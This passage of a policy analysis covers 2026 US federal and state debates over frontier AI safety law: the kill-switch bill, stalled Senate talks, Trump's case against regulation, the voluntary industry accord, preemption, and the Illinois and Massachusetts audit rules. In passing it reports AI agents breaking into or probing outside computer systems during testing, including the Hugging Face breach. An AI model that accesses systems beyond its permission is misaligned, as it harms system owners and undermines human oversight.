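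Kennedy tried to avoid all of this by seeking unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Senators mostly use it for uncontroversial measures. He told Everett and Gold that he did not know whether anyone would object, but that nothing else looked feasible soon. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the weeks after them too (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He also said of his fellow Republicans, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

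Paul's objection stopped the bill in the Senate on the day it appeared, and it never had a committee hearing or a recorded vote. Without his objection, it would have gone to the House, whose leaders planned no action on AI before the election. If the House had passed the same text, the bill would have gone to President Trump, who had called the fear of AI a hoax two days before Paul objected. Overriding a veto would have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Paul was therefore probably not the biggest obstacle Kennedy faced.

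Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach AI systems throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He also objected to the haste, telling reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" for the Senate to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day, without hearing from people who work in it or debating how to organise regulation.

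Whether his worry about doctors is justified depends on how a law defines the models it covers. Kennedy spoke of advanced models, and a definition based on computing power, like the one in SB 53, would not cover a small program that checks prescriptions. Some medical software runs on a frontier model and would stop working if the developer used the switch. That is a real drawback of shutting down a widely used model, but doctors would not have to build anything.

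The complaint about haste is stronger. No committee had examined the text, and a working kill switch is hard to define, as Newsom acknowledged in his order by giving a state agency two months to work out what one is. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further. He had reason to be suspicious, because Congress had been studying AI for three years. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had brought lawmakers and technology executives together to sketch a plan for AI, but no law on the safety of AI development had followed. Still, the House was about to leave and nothing could have passed before November, so accepting the study would have delayed Kennedy very little.

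### One week in common

The Senate returned from its August recess on 14 September, and the House planned to leave at the end of that week for six weeks, until after Election Day. A bill has to pass both chambers in identical form, and they had only one working week together. The Senate sat until about the end of the month, but anything it passed after the House left would have had to wait for the House to return.

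Other business also competed for Congress's time. Stanciuc quotes an Associated Press survey of members in both parties, who agreed that no AI legislation would advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work, including election security and a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" By 28 September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on what AI costs electricity customers.

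On 14 September, a group of House Democrats called on the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They wrote that reasonable people might disagree about how to regulate the technology, but not about the need to act. That wording let Democrats with different views on AI sign the same appeal. It also gave Johnson no particular bill to schedule, and the Democrats, as the minority, could not schedule one themselves.

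So the shortage of time was partly a choice. The Speaker sets the House's timetable and could have kept members in Washington, though few want to be there in October when they are up for re-election. Congress can also move quickly after a shock. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press. Solender lists the 2022 gun safety law among the large bipartisan measures that grew out of crises, and Congress passed it about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

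Many members evidently did not see the summer's incidents as such a moment. AI agents had broken into computer systems but killed nobody, and the worst dangers were still forecasts. Congress responds much more readily to disasters that have happened than to ones that experts expect.

### What the leaders wanted

Johnson did not think a law was needed. He told reporters on 15 September that the technology industry was overstating the risk of AI wiping out humanity. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and were free to slow down. But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium, because the United States would then lose its lead over China. Two days earlier he had warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules.

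The point about China is an argument against stopping AI development nationwide, which only the most restrictive proposals came close to doing. Kennedy's switch, Hawley's tests and the FRONTIER Act's audits would all have let companies keep training new models, although the FRONTIER Act allowed the government to suspend a particular model. Johnson could have opposed a moratorium and still brought one of these bills to a vote. His claim that companies can regulate themselves applies to these bills, but it is harder to reconcile with the requests for federal standards that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were making that week.

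Senate Republicans took more varied positions. John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, was helping to write an AI bill that he thought was the right approach, but he doubted it would make any progress with so much else going on. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution developed enough for a vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax. He still wanted the industry to first work out how to regulate itself, through something like the Manhattan Project. Congress could then write some of the industry's rules into law.

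Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post and a day before Kennedy went to the floor. Leaders who intended to pass a bill that month would have needed to start persuading their members by then.

Trump's opposition made passing a bill even less attractive. Republicans who voted for AI rules would be defying him weeks before an election, for a bill he might veto. That risk could deter them even without a veto threat against a particular bill. It also helps explain why Kennedy chose a procedure that required no recorded vote.

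Democrats generally favoured stricter regulation, but lawmakers within each party disagreed, according to Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts, but some of his members disliked her bill because it limited state law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal rules with independent testing and would not give up state laws for a weak federal standard.

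### The bipartisan Senate talks

The best chance of a law before the end of the year was private negotiations among Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. Klobuchar was the leading Democrat in the talks. In the previous Congress, she and Thune had got a related bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee.

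The three had not published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives its terms as Reuters learned them from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The law would override state AI laws.

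On paper this went well beyond Kennedy's switch. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty, and the Republican majority leader was now discussing a national one. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who runs the tests matters because a power to block unsafe models is of little use if the government has to rely on the developer's own results to decide which models are unsafe.

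The sponsors of the other bills also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. The choice affects what kind of problem the government considers AI to be. Homeland Security would treat a runaway model as an emergency, while Commerce is used to setting standards for an industry it also promotes. Members who agreed that Congress should act could therefore oppose one another's bills.

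On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators disagreed again over how far the bill should go, though it remained the most likely route to a law that year. Cruz had already cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. In mid-September he was working on another markup and wondered aloud whether the two parties would agree.

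On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks were at a standstill and that the committee would do nothing before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

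### Cruz blocks Warner's bill

That same Tuesday, Warner tried the procedure that had failed for Kennedy, asking for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to continue but expected Congress to be away until after 3 November. The Senate did pass two other Warner bills that week, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, so it could evidently still pass legislation when nobody objected strongly enough to stop it.

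Cruz may have objected because he was negotiating his own AI bill and, as a committee chair, would have given up control of the subject by letting a competing measure pass without a markup. This motive is inferred from his role, not taken from his own explanation. If it is right, his objection differed from Paul's. Paul doubted that Congress understood AI well enough to regulate it, while Cruz wanted to pass a law on terms he had helped to set.

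Lau and colleagues count the kill switch and risk management bills as the two AI safety bills that Republican senators prevented from passing quickly in September. In both cases a single senator's objection was enough. Senators who oppose a bill have no reason to speak up once a colleague has objected, so neither attempt showed how many of the other 99 would have voted for the bill.

Later on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed their voluntary safety accord at the White House. Republicans who preferred self-regulation could now point to this agreement, while the senators trying to write binding rules had no text to publish.

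### After the election

By October, people were arguing about what Congress might do in the lame-duck session. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would use those weeks to force through a bill of their choosing. The Thune and Klobuchar bill still seemed far from a deal. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support might have helped Lieu and Moran's bill more if it had come in July, though a chair's support does not bind the Speaker.

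Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could rule out stronger regulation later. Hashim wants strict rules, but his objection is a real problem for the view that some law must be better than none, because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it.

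The midterms on 3 November decided who will control Congress from 3 January 2027. Twenty-five days before the vote, Hashim and Irwin thought it increasingly likely that Democrats would take both the House and the Senate. Until January, the Congress elected in 2024 continues to sit, with Republicans in charge of both chambers. A change of majority can give a different party control of committees and floor time, and Lieu had already suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. But Trump could still veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and neither party can expect the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override him.

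The short September session explains why Congress held no vote that month, but the disagreements over substance lasted longer. Congress had time again in the lame-duck session after the election, and by 4 December it had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

The proposals did become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress at the start of December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which was a large change for the FRONTIER Act. Its July version would have displaced state rules for three years, a provision that lost it support among safety advocates.

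The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, that would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law, so Republicans may find the proposal harder to dismiss than its strictness suggests. But a licence for release would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during testing.

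The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its backers are two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They had published it only as a discussion draft, which sponsors use to invite comment before introducing a bill.

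This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not become law by then will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress passed it in its first month, they would start in the summer of 2028, after most of the presidential primaries.

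## The Trump administration's case against regulation

Any AI law that Congress passed would have gone to President Donald Trump, who rejected the reasons for it. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump attacked AI regulation in a series of social media posts. He argued that limits on AI would please only China and could ruin AI companies, that the danger was a hoax, and that a strong president was all the protection the country needed. By late November he had accepted that AI needed some careful management, but he still opposed strong rules.

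### Competition with China

Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The reasoning is that American rules bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so any delay they cause shrinks the US lead in a technology with military and commercial uses.

Altman had answered this over the weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. The United States would not lose its lead by observing a limit that China also observed. China might not agree to one, but Washington was not trying hard to find out. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration supporting compulsory testing and outside review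 for frontier models. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

The Trump administration had also accepted some delay. In June it effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials probably would not have done this if they thought every week counted against China. They evidently judged that an insecure American model could harm the country more than a late one, which is also the main argument for a law requiring testing before release. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long halt by the United States alone than against such a law.

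### The cost to industry

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Industry leaders have called for regulation before. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and smaller rivals complained that the law would lock in the company's lead. A company may want rules because they also bind its competitors, or because it can afford to comply more easily than a newcomer.

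Trump would have had a better argument if he had cited that second motive instead of bankruptcy, since AI rules might protect the largest labs from competition. California has partly addressed this concern by applying SB 53's heavier duties only to companies with large revenues.

Only some of the measures under discussion could plausibly bankrupt AI companies. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies of that size can pay for an audit. A long pause in training would threaten them more, because investors have paid for rapid growth. Share prices slipped on the morning of Trump's posts, as traders considered how a slower build-out would affect demand for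 chips and construction materials.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had served as Trump's AI "czar" and still advised him, made a more general economic case. In late May he wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and complained of "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. His complaint about the states has some merit, because a company that sells one model nationwide might have to satisfy many sets of rules, and the expense grows as the rules diverge. A single federal standard would solve that problem, but the president also opposed strong federal rules. Hardly anyone defends unnecessary regulation, so the dispute is over whether AI is dangerous enough to make rules necessary.

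### The "hoax"

Trump answered that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has also called a hoax. That Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the industry extremely well, but a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

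A hoax is a deliberate deception, but the people issuing the warnings have acted in ways that suggest they believe them. OpenAI held back models and paused some of its training. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers write such passages broadly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the passage is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Still, it would be odd for a company to invent such a risk while asking investors for money.

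Trump's posts also did not distinguish break-ins that had happened from disasters that people feared. Someone can reasonably doubt the feared disasters, including the internet takeover that Amodei forecast, and still want companies to report the break-ins they know about. In September, as Lau and colleagues recount, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including websites of the US government, which Trump led.

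The posts did not settle public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These views help explain why the White House soon wanted to show progress on safety, with the midterms six weeks away.

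### A strong president as the guardrail

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and the boast about intelligence attracted the attention. Roll Call quotes another line from the same day: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" This claim about existing power is the most serious part of his case, because the government may not need a new law if it can already stop a dangerous model.

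The administration had used such power that summer. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It created classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to review models before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Participation was formally voluntary. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models the same month, and in early August it reportedly finished the framework for the reviews but declined to publish it.

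The government was already regulating frontier AI, through decisions about individual companies rather than general rules. This approach lets officials respond to a new model in days, while Congress may need years to write a law that the next generation of models makes obsolete. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this point on 29 September, when he said the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

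Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Outside researchers cannot criticise a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that a programme is not really voluntary if the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. Its example was Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk. Trump claimed in his September posts to have stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The critics have the stronger argument, because a president with wide discretion can stop a dangerous model but can also punish a company for a contract dispute, and without published rules outsiders may not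 be able to tell which has happened.

Criminal law also fits what went wrong that summer poorly. Federal computer crime law mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and the developers had not intended their models to break into anything. A president also could not act on incidents that nobody had noticed, such as Anthropic's before July. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and by his own argument the country would then lose its guardrail if voters chose a weaker president.

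### The accord of 29 September

The day after the posts, Johnson said that he and Trump "are summoning" AI executives to the White House. On 19 September Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a new AI czar. He blamed Democrats for the growing concern about AI and promised that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

The meeting on 29 September produced the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a one-page document of fewer than 400 words. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. It had published its own code of conduct on 14 September.

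Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the terms. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

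On paper, the outside assessment went further than California law, which did not require AI developers to hire an auditor. But the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as it intended. Newsom had asked for advice on letting verification organizations decide which standards were adequate. That would address the weakness if California gave them that power by law.

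A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He pointed out that an audit, the strongest tool in the document, would not stop incidents like those of the summer. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing.

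Laws that predate the accord might still apply to companies that signed it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might have a case against a company that signed a public safety promise and ignored it. Trump did not suggest this. When asked about misuse of AI, he said "I believe we are going to nab them" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. People harmed by a model can also sue. OpenAI already faced a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, under a California law on unauthorized access to computers.

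Those involved disagreed about what they had signed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggested that the matter was largely settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The text left room for later "laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

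On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about the security of model testing because they wanted to keep releases on schedule. The report weakened the case for self-regulation, since an internal team of the kind the accord requires would face the same pressure. The board committee could help because it can hear from the team directly, but directors also answer to shareholders who want releases.

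Critics could also point to money. In 2025, some of the biggest individual gifts to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including a combined $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Donations that large buy access, but they do not prove that the donors wrote the policy. OpenAI was publicly asking for mandatory federal safety requirements that September and did not get them.

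### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name covers all AI, not only the superintelligence that Sanders wanted to ban. Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

Five days later, on Sunday 4 October, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel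 office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the interests of all Americans. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

An intelligence chief leads the force, the kind of arrangement Trahan had warned against when she argued for the Commerce Department. Ferguson's membership at least brought in the agency that could pursue a company for breaking its public promises.

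The force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027. It told AI labs to report incidents, although the president had called the danger a hoax a month earlier, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Newsom had asked for advice on a similar request when he proposed to widen the range of incidents that companies must report under SB 53. California's attorney general can seek a penalty in court for a breach of SB 53, but a presidential task force has no such power of its own. If a company refused to report, the force would have to rely on its members' agencies or on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

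### The November remarks

Trump softened his language further around the midterms. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

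Two of his four arguments had changed by then. He no longer treated every danger as invented, and no longer presented himself as the only guardrail. His arguments about China and burdens on industry remained, and they were enough to keep him opposed to the kind of law Congress was discussing. His remark about "guardrails" in early November did not commit him to signing anything, because the word can mean either a voluntary accord or a licence that the government can refuse. His statement two weeks later makes it much more likely that he meant a voluntary accord.

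### The attempt to displace state laws

The administration also wanted to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly so that it would qualify for a bill that could pass by a simple majority. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

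Later that July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed considering a state's "AI climate" when awarding federal funding, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump issued an executive order instead on 11 December 2025.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to use powers they already had. He directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override state rules. The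 order cited Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit that Musk's AI company had brought against the Colorado law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument depends on how Colorado dealt with discrimination between groups, so it would be of little use against SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

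The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may have discouraged some states, but California still enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 nine months after the order. Not all Republican-led states sided with Trump, either. Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which weakens Sacks's account of "woke" politicians obstructing the industry.

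Only Congress could override state laws across the board. In March 2026 the White House recommended that it bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that the subject crosses state lines and affects national security and foreign policy. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that Obernolte and Trahan made in June, which combined a shorter, three-year preemption with federal rules. The private Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Neither reached a floor vote before the midterms, and by December the sponsors of the three leading bills had agreed to leave stronger state laws in place.

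In 2025 Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering states anything in return. A year later they had to offer federal safety rules in exchange. Trump's opposition to strong federal rules made that bargain harder to strike, because state legislators have little reason to make way for a national standard that the president might veto.

### Whether California's laws are at risk

SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, and Congress had passed no law overriding it. A court challenge would need a legal ground that doesn't depend on a new federal statute. The December 2025 order named two in particular: that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations preempt them.

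The commerce argument looks weak. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a clearly excessive burden on national trade. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that barred the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. SB 53 applies the same tests to companies wherever they are based. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a rule that put verifiers in those offices would regulate conduct inside the state.

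Existing regulations offered little basis for preempting SB 53, because there was no federal law on frontier AI safety for it to contradict. A disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission could create a conflict, since SB 53 relies on disclosure. But the commission would first have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI developers. Its statute covers communications by wire and radio, and a court might well decide that this doesn't include training a model.

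A free speech challenge is more promising for opponents of SB 53. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. California would reply that the law requires factual information about a product's safety, which courts more readily allow states to require. A kill switch requirement would be less vulnerable to this argument because it would regulate what a company can do with its model, not what it must publish.

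The argument most specific to frontier AI is national security. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress rather than the states must control a technology so central to security and foreign relations. There is a related argument in constitutional law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. If Trump negotiated an AI agreement with China, the Justice Department could argue that California's rules interfered with it. The September accord would not support that argument, because he made it with American companies rather than another country.

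SB 813 and AB 1405 are harder to challenge than SB 53 because neither requires a developer to submit to an audit, though auditors might object to the registration rules. California might face less legal risk if it imposed a future shutoff requirement through its own purchasing. Trump's December 2025 order asked his advisers to propose federal preemption that would exempt state procurement, and courts generally give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator.

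Neither the White House nor the Justice Department appears to have responded publicly to Newsom's order. Trump published his "AI Force" post a day after the order, but Lau and colleagues present it as part of his answer to the wider AI debate. He made his remark about "robust regulation" to foreign leaders, a day after the November report. The litigation task force would also have had little to challenge, since the order imposed no duty on any company. Developers and the federal government would have little reason to sue until California enacted a kill switch or compulsory audits.

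## State action in place of federal law, and the AI companies' part in it

State legislators pursued AI bills while the argument over preemption continued. By September 2026 there were more than 600 such bills in 47 states, 24% more than the year before, according to the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures. Axios reported the count on the day of the order (Curi, 2026, *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*).

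The number shows that legislators in almost every state were interested in AI, but it is a poor measure of regulation. Most state bills never become law, and a bill on faked campaign videos counts as much as one on catastrophic risk. Legislators may introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and AI rules inside a larger bill, as in Massachusetts, are easy to miss. By December only California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for frontier developers.

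Laws in three states can still have a national effect, because companies rarely build a separate model for each state. Lawmakers estimated that these three states made up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Law firms advising AI companies described the three laws differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for disclosure, since a company can probably write one safety framework that satisfies all three states, but the states had begun to diverge on outside checks.

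### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, one of the contenders, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes its definitions and thresholds largely from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it covers much the same few companies. Each must adopt its own framework for frontier AI safety and hire an independent third party once a year to report on whether it has complied. No other state required this annual third-party report.

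Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become compulsory a year later.

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. This is useful because a company can easily drop an unchecked promise when a release is late. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year, while one that missed a few of its own strict rules could fail, so the audit might even encourage companies to promise less.

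### Massachusetts: repeated tests of the models

The Massachusetts Senate voted for stricter rules, under which outsiders would examine the models directly and judge how dangerous they are, regardless of the developer's framework. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered on 23 July, sets out the procedure.

A large frontier developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models at least every 180 days. The report would also have to cover models used only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything the company has released. It would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The company would then have 30 days to engage an outside evaluator, and in any case would need an independent evaluation at least every 120 days.

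The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could question the company about them. Its own report would cover each type of catastrophic risk, how far the models could automate AI research, and any disagreements with the company. The evaluator would have to publish a version of this report within 30 days of delivering it. There would also be a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

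The catastrophes in question are those that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion or more in property damage (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The state could not use an evaluator's findings to halt development. Rush's amendment also attaches no separate fine to the evaluations, so enforcement would depend on the rest of the bill. Much of the pressure on companies would come from publicity. If an evaluator publicly warned that a model was dangerous and the company carried on, customers could leave, and anyone the model later harmed would have a stronger case in court.

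This would work only if the evaluators were independent, but the companies would normally pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). To reduce that pressure, the Massachusetts text would require evaluators to disclose their funding to the attorney general, who could arrange pooled money to replace some of the companies' payments. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, though these might take account of feedback from the developers those evaluators had assessed.

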